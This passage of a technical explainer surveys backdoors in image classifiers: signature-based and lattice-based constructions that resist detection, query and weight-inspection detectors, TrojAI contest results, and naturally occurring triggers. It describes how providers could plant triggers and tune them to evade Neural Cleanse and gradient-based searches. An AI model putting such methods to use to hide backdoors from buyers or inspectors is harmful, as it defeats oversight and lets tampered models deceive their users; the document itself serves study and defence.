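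To build the backdoor, the provider treats every image as having three parts. The part σ consists of the bits in certain fixed places, enough to hold a signature. The part y is a single bit, and w is the rest of the image. For a classifier f with two labels, "allowed" (+1) and "prohibited" (−1), the backdoored version f̃ is

f̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if Verify accepts σ as a signature on (w, y)

f̃(w, y, σ) = f(w, y, σ) otherwise

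In an ordinary photo, the bits in σ's position are part of the picture and have essentially no chance of forming a valid signature. To get a photo of a gun past the classifier, the provider sets y to 0, signs (w, y) with its private key and writes the signature into σ's position. If the signature has n bits, at most n + 1 bits of the image change. The private key is the backdoor key, and it never leaves the provider.

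### Why queries can't reveal it

The proof that this backdoor is undetectable with query access is short. The two classifiers f and f̃ give the same output on every image that doesn't contain a valid signature, so a tester can tell them apart only by submitting an image that does. Suppose an efficient testing program had a real chance of doing this. A forger could then run the program, check every image it submits with the public verification key, and keep the first valid signature. That would be a forgery, which the scheme is supposed to make infeasible. It follows that

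| Pr[tester reports a backdoor in f̃] − Pr[tester reports a backdoor in f] | ≤ Pr[forgery]

"Efficient" here means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the signature's length. The buyer may choose each image based on earlier outputs and use any method of analysis, including ones not yet invented.

Secure signature schemes exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist. Goldwasser and colleagues prove under this assumption that every training procedure can be given a backdoor that is undetectable with query access and also *non-replicable*.

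The definition of "non-replicable" compares two people who both have the backdoored classifier. One of them can also ask for triggered versions of as many images as she likes. The backdoor is non-replicable if this help makes her at most negligibly better at producing a new pair of nearby images with different labels. The comparison is needed because most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which either person might find without help.

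The signature backdoor meets this definition because the signed message includes the rest of the image, so a signature copied from one photo is invalid on another. A buyer that finds a triggered photo in its logs can reproduce the error by submitting the same file again, as long as the provider hasn't changed the classifier, but the buyer can't make a second example. A single misclassified photo would look much like an ordinary mistake to a sceptical outsider.

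The theorem doesn't cover a buyer who can read the model. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the verification circuit, which runs beside the original network. They show that for certain signature schemes the circuit fits into a network only four layers deep, so it could sit inside a large classifier without making it any deeper, but they don't prove that it would look like a product of training. The buyer of an open copy may therefore find the circuit and conclude that the classifier has a backdoor. Even then, the buyer couldn't produce an image that activates it, because the verification key doesn't help anyone to sign. Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads all the weights requires a different construction.

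### The signature backdoor on real images

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers. They left an ordinary trained ResNet-18 network unchanged and placed a decoder and a signature checker beside it. The accomplice hides a message and its signature in the last bits of certain colour values. If the signature is valid, the checker rearranges the output scores so that a wrong label gets the highest score.

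| Test images | Accuracy without the backdoor | Accuracy with a valid signature | Accuracy with the signature in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | 92.26% | 0.80% | 92.29% |
| ImageNet (larger photos, 1,000 classes) | 80.11% | 1.03% | 80.11% |

Shifting the signature by even one pixel stopped the backdoor from activating. On ordinary images the network's output passes through unchanged, so the backdoor does not reduce clean accuracy. In this respect it is better for the attacker than most backdoors planted through training, which usually reduce accuracy a little.

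This version lacks part of the guarantee, however. The signed message consists of a text chosen by the attacker and the image's true label, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues sign the rest of the image. Unless the attacker ties the text to the picture, anyone who knows where the bits are could copy them from one triggered photo into another and activate the backdoor there, so the provider would no longer be the only one able to use it. Signing the image's own content would fix this.

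The extra components also slow the classifier down. With one of the two signature schemes tested, decoding took up to 25.8 times as long as the network's normal calculation. The decoder has to examine every image because any of them could contain a signature. The theorem covers a tester who sees only outputs, but a real buyer can also measure how long the classifier takes. On a sealed copy, an unexplained delay would be a reason to ask questions, although the buyer may not know how fast an honest copy should be. Ngo and colleagues expect that better engineering could cut the delay considerably, and the relative delay is already smaller for larger networks. The shorter signatures, of 512 bits, fit into even the smallest photos. The slower scheme, which resists attacks by quantum computers, needs about 19,000 bits and fits only into the larger ones.

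Their attack also assumes that the image reaches the decoder exactly as the accomplice prepared it, which is hard to ensure when the image passes through a camera or an upload.

### Detectors that work through queries

Many backdoors are much easier to find than this one. A buyer can add candidate triggers to its own images and check whether the classifier's predictions change, instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up by chance. Hwang and Seok (2026) calculate in *What Response Marginals Miss* that if a share ρ of all candidate triggers works, L random candidates all fail with probability (1 − ρ)ᴸ, the same formula as for the acceptance test. Practical detectors do better than random guessing because they use the outcome of each attempt to choose the next.

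The first detector to rely on queries alone was B3D, which Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, designed for customers of commercial classifiers. For each label c, the program looks for a small patch that makes the classifier give that label to almost any image. It tries to minimize

(error in reaching label c, summed over clean images) + λ · (size of the patch)

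where λ sets how much a larger patch counts against a candidate. The program tries random variations of the patch, sees which ones reduce the total, and shifts its next guesses in that direction. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the program reports a backdoor.

Dong and colleagues tested hundreds of classifiers, about a quarter of them clean. B3D was correct for 97.5% of the classifiers trained on small photos, 100% of those trained on German traffic signs and 96% of those trained on ten classes of ImageNet. It matched or beat two methods that need the weights. All the main tests used backdoors that the researchers had planted by poisoning training data, with small patches as triggers.

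B3D needs the score for every label, but a provider can return only the winning label. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) presents a detector for that case, which needs 40 clean images per class. The detector looks for small changes that push images towards each label in turn. These changes are spread over the image for a normal label, but for a backdoor's target label they tend to cluster on a few pixels, roughly where the trigger goes.

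A single image isn't enough to detect this. In one experiment, the highest peak for a target label fell within the normal range 47% of the time. But if the program takes the highest peak from six images, the chance that all six look normal is about 0.47⁶, or 1%. On three collections of photos, AEVA correctly identified at least 86.7% of the backdoored classifiers for each type of attack, and at least 95.4% of the clean ones.

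AEVA stops working when the trigger is large, or when the attacker targets several labels at once, because then no label stands out from the others. Guo and colleagues reply that such attacks are less stealthy. That is a fair point about a visible sticker in a carefully watched dataset, but it is less reassuring when the attacker is the provider, who controls the data and can test a backdoor against AEVA before delivery.

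*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) is the detector closest to this buyer's situation. It is designed for a developer who has one copy of a classifier from an untrusted firm, a few clean images and no access to its internals, and who wants to check it for a backdoor before the product goes on sale. The detector works through a list of trigger types, such as patches, faint overlays, colour filters and geometric warps, and looks for the trigger with the highest attack success rate.

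The plain success rate is a poor guide for a search, since a slightly better trigger often doesn't change any labels. So they use a smoothed version. For each image, let δ be the target label's score minus the best score of any other label. The program then maximizes the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

over the images, where λ here controls the amount of smoothing. This average rises as soon as the target label starts to catch up with the leader. The program sometimes accepts a worse trigger early in the search, so that it doesn't get stuck.

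DeBackdoor separated clean from backdoored classifiers perfectly or nearly perfectly in most tests. It was perfect on backdoors triggered by warping the image, where AEVA did little better than guessing and B3D had some success only on handwritten digits. In the small-image tests, DeBackdoor did worst on digits with large patches, because a patch could redraw one digit as another, so even clean classifiers seemed to have a trigger.

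Popovic and colleagues compare their program to antivirus software. The program can miss a new type of attack until someone adds that type to the list. It can also flag a *watermark*, a harmless secret response that some firms build into a classifier to prove ownership. A buyer who gets an alarm should therefore ask the provider for an explanation before drawing conclusions.

The search typically takes 10,000 steps with 32 images each, or about 320,000 queries per label. That comes to about 14 million queries for a classifier with 43 traffic signs. At the reported rate of about a minute per label, a buyer with a sealed copy can run them in under an hour on one fast graphics processor. If the classifier is hosted, the provider would see millions of strange images and could answer them differently from ordinary ones.

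False alarms also matter if backdoors are rare. On small photos, B3D raised an alarm for 2 of 50 clean classifiers and 147 of 150 backdoored ones. If one classifier in 1,000 on the market had a backdoor of this kind, testing 1,000 classifiers would produce about 40 false alarms and one true one.

### Why the detectors don't contradict the theorem

The theorem shows that some backdoors escape every efficient query test. It does not rule out finding others, and the detectors find many that a network has learned from examples. Such a network generalises, so patterns similar to the trigger often work too, and even a pattern that fails to trigger the backdoor can raise the target label's score. Dong and colleagues found that the patches their program recovered often differed from the planted ones in position and appearance.

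Hwang and Seok show how much the information from failed attempts matters. Their tester has unlimited computing power and knows that the classifier is one of H possible versions, each with its own working trigger. They construct two families of versions with the same success rate for every trigger on every version and the same overall frequency of each label for each query. In the first family, the wrong labels returned by failed attempts let the tester rule out large groups of versions at once. In the second, an unlucky tester rules out only one version at a time. The table gives the worst-case number of queries for the best possible strategy.

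| Possible versions (H) | First family | Second family | Either family, if the tester learns only whether a trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

Hwang and Seok confirmed the first two rows with trained image classifiers; the last row follows from their formulas.

The last column describes the buyer's position against the signature backdoor. An image with one wrong bit in its signature gets exactly the output that the clean classifier would have given. The scores don't change, so B3D and DeBackdoor can't use them to guide their search for the trigger. AEVA has no cluster of sensitive pixels to find, because changing a few bits at random almost never produces a valid signature. Popovic and colleagues assume that some trigger on their list works on most images, whereas here every image needs its own signature. Their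 search method would eventually find the best trigger, but only in the way that trying every possible signature would.

A clean result from these detectors is therefore good evidence that the classifier has no patch or warp backdoor planted by poisoning the training data, as a careless provider or a single dishonest employee might do, but hardly any evidence that a provider that knows some cryptography hasn't planted a backdoor.

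### Tests for adversarial robustness

A buyer could test whether the classifier is *robust* instead of looking for a trigger. A classifier is robust if no small change to an image alters its label, so a robust classifier cannot have a backdoor that works through small changes. A typical test tries small changes to an image, keeps those that bring the classifier closer to assigning another label, and repeats. If the test finds no change that alters the label, it counts the image as robust.

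The signature backdoor defeats this search for the same reason it defeats the detectors. The scores don't show whether a change brings the image closer to triggering the backdoor, so a cleverer search wouldn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a perfect training method, whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. A malicious provider adds the signature backdoor to one of these classifiers, and every image now has a triggered version close to it. Any efficient robustness test that uses only queries must pass the original and the backdoored classifier with almost the same probability. If it reliably passed one and failed the other, it would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out.

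Testing larger changes would not help either. With a 512-bit signature, a triggered photo differs from the original in at most 513 numbers, each by one brightness level. The test is already meant to cover that photo, but finding it by search is impractical.

A buyer who runs the test anyway may learn how easily an outsider could fool the classifier, which matters if it will be used in a car or a moderation system. But a poor score isn't evidence of sabotage, because most honestly trained classifiers have adversarial examples too.

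## Can examining the weights of a licensed copy reveal a backdoor?

The buyer of an open copy can run every query test and also read the weights. Reading them one by one is hopeless, because there are millions and a single weight means nothing. Inspection programs instead use the weights to search for a trigger that might cause a particular wrong label, or compare the weights statistically with those of other networks.

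### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a small patch that makes the classifier give every image the same label. The query-based detector B3D looks for the same kind of patch but has to guess how to improve it, whereas Neural Cleanse uses the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the scores. Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026), a paper on a new attack.

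A candidate patch has two parts. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the patch covers that pixel, and the pattern p holds the patch's colours. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each label c, the program adjusts m and p to minimize the same total as B3D: the error in reaching label c plus λ times the patch size, measured here as the sum of the mask values. *Poison-then-Hide* sets λ = 0.02, adds a slight penalty for ragged masks, and runs the search for up to 300 steps per label, stopping once the network's average confidence in label c reaches 99%.

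In a clean network, it should take a large patch to make every image look like a stop sign. A planted trigger provides a shortcut, so the attacker's target label should need a much smaller patch than the others. Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the search finds patches with these sizes (mask sums):

96, 88, 104, 92, 110, 85, 99, 101, 94, 31

The median is 95. The distances from the median are 1, 7, 9, 3, 15, 10, 4, 6, 1 and 64, and the median of those distances, called the *median absolute deviation* or MAD, is 6.5. *BELT* (2023) gives the score as

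anomaly index = |smallest size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD) = 64 / 9.64 ≈ 6.6

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor, so this classifier clearly fails. With the mean and standard deviation, the score would be only 2.8, because the one tiny patch inflates the standard deviation. A provider that knows the test could aim for a trigger that Neural Cleanse can't shrink below 76, which would give an index just under 2.

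On a bell curve, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre, so an index above 2 is unusual for any one label in a clean network. Papers often misread this as a 95% chance that the model has a backdoor, but that probability also depends on how common backdoors are. False alarms also become more likely as the number of labels grows. If patch sizes in a clean network were independent and followed a bell curve, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the centre. The chance that at least one does would be about 21% with ten labels and 63% with 43 traffic signs. Real patch sizes don't follow a bell curve exactly, so a buyer should calibrate the threshold on clean networks if it has any.

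Calibration doesn't always help. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports an index of 1.32 for a clean ten-class network and 0.81 and 1.65 for two backdoored ones. All three pass, and no other threshold would separate the clean network from both of the others. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) also found the search itself unstable. Its settings need careful tuning for the dataset, the network and the shape of the trigger, which the buyer doesn't know. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), which tests backdoors designed to appear only after compression, Neural Cleanse performed reasonably in 7 of 36 settings but still failed to identify the target label.

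Searching label by label is slow, too. A later program, K-Arm, spends its time on the labels whose patches are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier programs, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme on backdoor detection. The search grows much larger if a trigger works on only one kind of image, such as stop signs, because the program then has to consider pairs of true and target labels. With 43 types of sign, there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs.

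### Triggers that aren't patches

A colour filter or a slight warp changes nearly every pixel, so no small mask can reproduce it. FeatureRE therefore looks for the trigger inside the network. The early layers of a classifier turn an image into *features*, numbers that describe its content, and the later layers use them to choose a label. FeatureRE relies on the observation that a trigger in a backdoored network tends to fix certain features at the same values whatever the image shows, and that these values then decide the label. This means the triggered images lie on a *hyperplane*, a flat surface in the space of features.

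FeatureRE searches for a transformation of the image that would trigger a backdoor while barely changing how the picture looks. Reese and colleagues report that it identified 93% of networks correctly in its developers' tests, which included the BadNets patches and a warping attack.

UNICORN generalises the search further. It treats every trigger as a replacement of some elements of the image, but not necessarily of pixels. A faint ripple across a photo, for example, replaces a few elements once the photo is written as a sum of waves. UNICORN learns a conversion φ from pixels to a suitable space at the same time as it learns the mask and pattern:

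x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · p)

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. Across eight attacks, the triggers that UNICORN recovered worked on 95.6% of images on average. That figure measures how well UNICORN reconstructs triggers in backdoored networks, not how often it raises false alarms, and a search with so much freedom has more ways to find an apparent trigger in a clean network.

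All these programs follow a gradient, here the direction in which a small change to the candidate trigger improves it most. An attacker can make that direction misleading. GRASP, an attack from the same research programme, does this by changing how the network's output varies near triggered images. It got past gradient-based searches without weakening the backdoor.

### Comparing weights

Some tests read the weights without running the network on any image. The simplest looks at the last layer, which calculates each label's score as a weighted sum of the features. In most networks the features can't be negative. If a trigger has to send every kind of image to one label, that label must accept a much wider range of features than the others, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large number. The test adds up the weights for each label and calculates

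Q = (largest sum − second largest sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

A Q close to 1 means that one label stands far apart from the rest. The calculation takes almost no time, but it works only for a backdoor that sends every triggered input to a single label. A provider could also easily rescale the weights to hide the difference.

A more general approach is to train a second program to recognise backdoored networks. The detector's developer trains many classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and records statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread and extreme values of the weights. An ordinary statistical classifier then learns to separate the two groups. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a related method called MNTD. It trains small "shadow" classifiers with many randomly chosen backdoors, shows them all the same images,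 and trains a second network to recognise the backdoored ones from their outputs. MNTD also adjusts the images to make the outputs as informative as possible. Because it needs only outputs, it works on sealed copies as well.

Statistical methods are fast once trained, but they produce only a probability that the classifier has a backdoor. A buyer with just a suspicious pattern of weights can't demonstrate a backdoor to the provider, as they could by putting a recovered trigger on a photo and showing the result.

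### What the contests found

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme launched in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams wrote detectors, and NIST ran them on its own computers, without internet access, on neural networks the teams had never seen. Over the programme, NIST and its partners built 19,264 networks, about half with backdoors. About 6,800 of the networks were image classifiers.

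Many of the classifiers recognise traffic signs. The organisers pasted signs onto street photos and used coloured polygons or whole-image colour filters as triggers. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. The organisers also put polygons on other signs and kept the correct labels, so the network had to learn the full condition rather than react to any polygon.

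They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The table shows the best results that Reese and colleagues list for each approach.

| Round | Trigger search (AUC) | Weight comparison (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 | not listed |
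| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.93 | not listed |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The last two rows involve networks that both find and label objects in a photo. The August 2022 round used two architectures and one dataset, so a program trained on the sample networks was well prepared for the rest. The February 2023 round mixed datasets and architectures, and weight comparison did much worse. A buyer's situation is closer to the February 2023 round, because the buyer has one network from one provider and no labelled sample networks made in the same way.

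Other results from the programme also suggest that these scores are higher than a buyer could expect. The organisers ran detectors built for one traffic-sign round on the networks from two others. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for and poorly on both of the others, though another team's became more general over time. The image triggers also worked nearly every time. On language models with less reliable triggers, detection barely changed in one round, but in another, detectors that had been perfect fell to roughly the level of guessing in the worst case. The people who built the networks made them as tests and didn't tune each backdoor against the detectors, as a dishonest provider could.

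Reese and colleagues consider trigger search arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. It performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Weight comparison was best on small networks when a good set of reference models was available. A detector that worked for one type of AI often failed on another.

### With and without a clean reference

If a buyer knows which public network the provider fine-tuned, they can download the original and subtract its weights from those of the licensed copy. The difference shows what the provider changed, including any backdoor added during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, so most of their value comes from the public network, and subtraction removes that part. Subtracting reference weights raised the AUC of one weight-comparison method from 0.90 to 0.96 in TrojAI's August 2022 round and from 0.97 to 0.99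 in the September 2022 round. A backdoor that was already in the public network would not appear in the difference, because subtraction would remove it too.

Comparing two networks' weights position by position is meaningless if the networks were trained separately from random starting weights. The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, does not change what the network does. The weight in a given position therefore serves a different function in each network.

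The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 contest, used networks of this kind. Its public training set had 250 for each of four image tasks, half with backdoors. Reese and colleagues include an experiment on them with a simple remedy, which is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing them:

| Task | AUC, original order | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
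| Small photos, 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Small photos, 100 classes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Each trial used only about 25 held-out networks, all from the same makers as the training examples, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Sorting the weights also discards their positions, which are useful when the networks share an ancestor. In one comparison on such networks, sorting lowered the AUC for a common architecture from 1.0 to 0.80.

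A buyer could build its own reference set of networks if the classifier is small. On simple pictures of clothing, 20 training networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and the method still worked when the test networks had a different trigger from the training networks. For a large commercial classifier, the buyer would have to train dozens of comparable networks, an expense it was trying to avoid by licensing one. It would also have to guess the provider's data and training settings, since a legitimate difference in either could look like tampering.

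A buyer without any reference has to compare the labels within one network, as Neural Cleanse and the last-layer test do. This works if the attacker favours one label. But a backdoor that affects all labels alike, such as the one that makes a network classify every digit as the next one up, doesn't make any label stand out.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. The organisers counted the clean networks that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored, and found 7 of 50 in the first round, 11 of 144 in the third and 6 of 144 in the fourth. Those in the fourth round tended to have been trained more strongly against adversarial examples, so a provider that works harder on robustness may be more likely to be falsely accused.

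One explanation is that clean networks have weaknesses that behave like triggers. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect "trigger" for a label that nobody had attacked. On a set of small photos, the patch for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, searched for such weaknesses in 54 ordinary networks from trusted sources. They looked for triggers of the kinds used in 20 published attacks and found 315, with at least one in every network. In a widely used image classifier from the official website of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels made the classifier give 93.8% of 50,000 test photos the same label. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, while a planted patch they show for comparison covered 4.6%. In another network, a trigger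 that changed its position and pattern to suit each photo made the network label every cat as a bird. Tao and colleagues think the main cause is the make-up of the training data.

TrojAI's organisers reached a milder conclusion. They optimised patches of three sizes against the traffic-sign networks from September 2022, both clean and backdoored. Large patches usually worked on both kinds of network. Some patches turned out to reproduce a planted trigger. Excluding those, no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The organisers therefore regard planted triggers as a different class of attack from optimised patches. The two studies are compatible, because the 80% limit holds only for small patches on signs, in networks that already had some training against adversarial examples, while Tao and colleagues tried many types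 of trigger on networks from general use. A buyer's classifier could resemble either group.

One way to reduce false alarms is a program called Ex-Ray, which compares the internal features that a suspected trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two labels. If they are mostly the same, as they would be for an airplane-shaped patch, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. The check also gives a provider a reason to build its trigger out of natural features.

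The buyer can also look at what the search recovered, but may not recognise the trigger. In a 2024 contest, researchers recovered triggers from a single network with 16 backdoors, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the second-best entry, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face, but only 17% recognised a strawberry. For triggers that changed the texture of the whole image, between 5% and 27% chose correctly.

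*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, October 2026) extends the idea of a natural backdoor with "Backdoor-as-a-Service", an attack that uses only queries to a classifier nobody has tampered with. A program applies random distortions to an image, such as changes of brightness or colour in certain regions, and keeps those that make the classifier respond differently to two groups of images. It combines and varies these distortions over many generations to produce a wrapper. The wrapper distorts each new image, submits it and uses the classifier's response to answer a question the classifier was never meant to address. Cerreta and Costa made a digit reader recognise a letter, and turned a commercial filter for sexual images into a classifier of people's demographic group.

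This attack lets the attacker learn something about photos she already has, which harms whoever runs the classifier. It doesn't get a banned photo past the filter. The result resembles that of the planted backdoor that made a face counter identify people, but this attack involves no tampering for an inspector to find.

### What does "backdoored" mean, then?

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by the classifier's behaviour, regardless of whether anyone caused it. The classifier must be accurate, and a single transformation must make it assign the target label to most images of the victim class without changing how a person would classify them. By this definition, all 54 of their networks are vulnerable, so asking whether a classifier has a backdoor is no longer useful.

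TrojAI instead labelled a network as backdoored only if the organisers had planted something in it. An alarm on any other network counted as an error, even if the detector had found a patch that worked. Choudhary and colleagues combine the two ideas. They call a classifier clean if it does its task and isn't susceptible to a trigger that an attacker planted, and add that any classifier that gives the same labels as a clean one on every image is also clean.

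A carmaker that wants to know whether a sticker can defeat its sign reader should care about how the classifier behaves, since a natural weakness is just as dangerous on the road as a planted one. If it wants to cancel the contract or sue, it needs to know whether the provider planted the weakness. An effective patch is weak evidence of that, because honest networks have them too. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the provider's records or a trigger too peculiar to be an accident.

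*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that without assumptions about the training data, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose every sign with a yellow sticker in the training photos is labelled "speed limit". A town may put yellow stickers on its speed-limit signs, or an attacker may have added the photos. If the photos and training settings are the same in both cases, the resulting network is also the same, so inspecting it cannot reveal which happened.

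In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test. They prove that a universal detector, one that knows nothing about the attacker, is impossible except in very small cases. In a simplified example, either honest training produces network A and the attacker produces network B, or the other way round. A detector that doesn't know which case it is in raises an alarm on A with the same probability in both. That probability is its false alarm rate in the first case and its detection rate in the second, so the detector can't have a low false alarm rate in the first and a high detection rate in the second.

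Every working detector relies on an assumption. Neural Cleanse requires the trigger to be small and to favour one label. FeatureRE requires it to fix the values of a few features, and weight comparison requires honest networks to resemble those in the reference set. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in specific settings. In practice, this depends on whether the attack meets the detector's assumptions.

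These detectors might catch many attackers. An employee who copies a published attack, or a middleman who edits a model in an afternoon, may not know which tests the buyer runs. The detectors work best on planted patches of the BadNets type. The buyer of an open copy can also keep the file, which the provider can no longer change, and scan it again when better detectors appear.

This argument is weaker against a provider with a research department. Such a provider can run every published detector before delivery and, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did, train the network to pass. It can also choose a backdoor whose concealment has a mathematical basis. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12 against the one Choudhary and colleagues built, on a scale where 0 is guessing.

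## Can a provider plant a backdoor that no inspection could find?

Cryptographers have proved that, for some networks, there are backdoors that no efficient inspection program can detect, including programs nobody has written yet, even when the buyer can read all the weights. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. The implications for a buyer depend on the type of network and on which networks the proof treats as clean.

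### The guessing game

Researchers define *white-box undetectability* through a game between a challenger and an inspector. In the version that Choudhary and colleagues use, it goes like this:

1. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, it picks a network from the *reference distribution*, a collection of clean networks with a probability for each. On tails, it picks a backdoored network.
2. The challenger gives the inspector the whole network, including the architecture and all the weights.
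3. The inspector answers "clean" or "backdoored".

The inspector's score is its *advantage*:

advantage = | 2 · Pr[the inspector is right] − 1 |

An inspector's advantage is the absolute difference between their alarm rates on backdoored and clean networks. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1. An inspector who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12.

A backdoor is white-box undetectable if the advantage of every efficient inspector shrinks to zero as the network grows. Goldwasser and colleagues require it to shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the network's size, while Choudhary and colleagues allow it to shrink to zero at any rate. Neither definition sets a limit for a network of a particular size, so an inspector could do well on a real product without contradicting the theorem.

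The inspector may both read the network and run it on test images. If backdoored networks were noticeably less accurate than the reference networks, the inspector could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. A network with an undetectable backdoor must therefore also pass the buyer's acceptance test.

### Two problems that seem to be hard

The proofs rely on puzzles in which somebody has hidden a faint pattern in random numbers.

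In *sparse PCA*, the solver receives t points, each a list of d numbers. Either all the numbers are independent draws from a standard bell curve, or each point has the form

y = g + √θ · u · v

where g is the same kind of noise, u is a new random number for each point, and v is a secret direction that is the same for all of them. Only k of the d entries of v differ from zero, which is why the problem is called sparse. The effect is a small spike of variance: the points have a variance of 1 + θ along v and 1 in every direction at right angles to it.

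Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most, finds v if the spike is strong. If the spike is faint and there are few points, some other direction will have a larger spread by chance, and PCA will return that one. The solver could instead try every set of k coordinates, but with d = 512 and k = 22 there are about 2 × 10³⁸ sets. Cleverer methods exist, but researchers conjecture that no efficient method works when k is at most √d and θ is small compared with k√(log d / t). Their main evidence is that such a method would also solve the *planted clique* problem, which is to detect a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

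*Continuous Learning With Errors*, or CLWE, hides a repeating pattern instead of a spike. The solver gets random points y, each with a number z between 0 and 1. Either z is random too, or it is the fractional part of

γ⟨y, s⟩ + e

where s is a secret direction, γ is a large constant and e is a small random error. The notation ⟨y, s⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

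Keeping only the points whose z is close to ½ leaves thin parallel layers at right angles to s, nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows s can project the points onto it and see the layers, but to anyone else the points look like an ordinary round cloud. PCA doesn't help, because the layers are so close together that the variance along s is almost the same as in any other direction.

An efficient algorithm for CLWE would also approximately solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. But Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that known algorithms solve sparse PCA faster than exponential time, so it can't support a guarantee as strong as the one for the signature-based backdoor.

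### Hiding the key in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues built their 2022 white-box backdoors for networks with one hidden layer of random weights. One type uses *random Fourier features*. For two labels, +1 and −1, such a network computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

An honest provider draws the lists gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the weights wᵢ.

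A dishonest provider first chooses a backdoor key, a list of numbers as long as the image. It then draws each gᵢ from a layered cloud instead of a round one, so that ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ is very close to a whole number plus ½. To activate the backdoor, the accomplice adds the key to the image. Inside each cosine, this adds some number of full turns, which have no effect, and one half turn, which reverses the sign:

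cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + key⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the label flips.

The provider does everything else honestly. It can use the buyer's own data and any method of training the wᵢ, including one designed to make the network robust. An inspector who could tell this network from an honestly made one could also tell the layered cloud from the round one, and so solve CLWE. The proof still holds if the provider hands over the training data and the random numbers it used. A buyer who checks that the provider ran the agreed program on the agreed data would also have to check that the random numbers were generated honestly.

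The other construction uses *ReLU* networks, which replace negative numbers with zero, and hides a sparse PCA spike along a secret direction v in the random weights. The accomplice adds a multiple of v to the image, which widens the spread of the signals ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ entering the hidden layer. Because the layer cuts off only the negative signals, a wider spread raises the average output. For bell-curve signals centred on zero, that average is about 0.4 times their standard deviation. With enough neurons, the total can cross the threshold at which the label changes.

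The Fourier backdoor is easy to copy because the accomplice adds the same key to every image. A buyer who found both the original and altered versions of one image could add the difference between them to its own test photos and demonstrate the backdoor. Such copying is impossible with the signature construction. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and impossible to copy.

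### A working version, and a weakness

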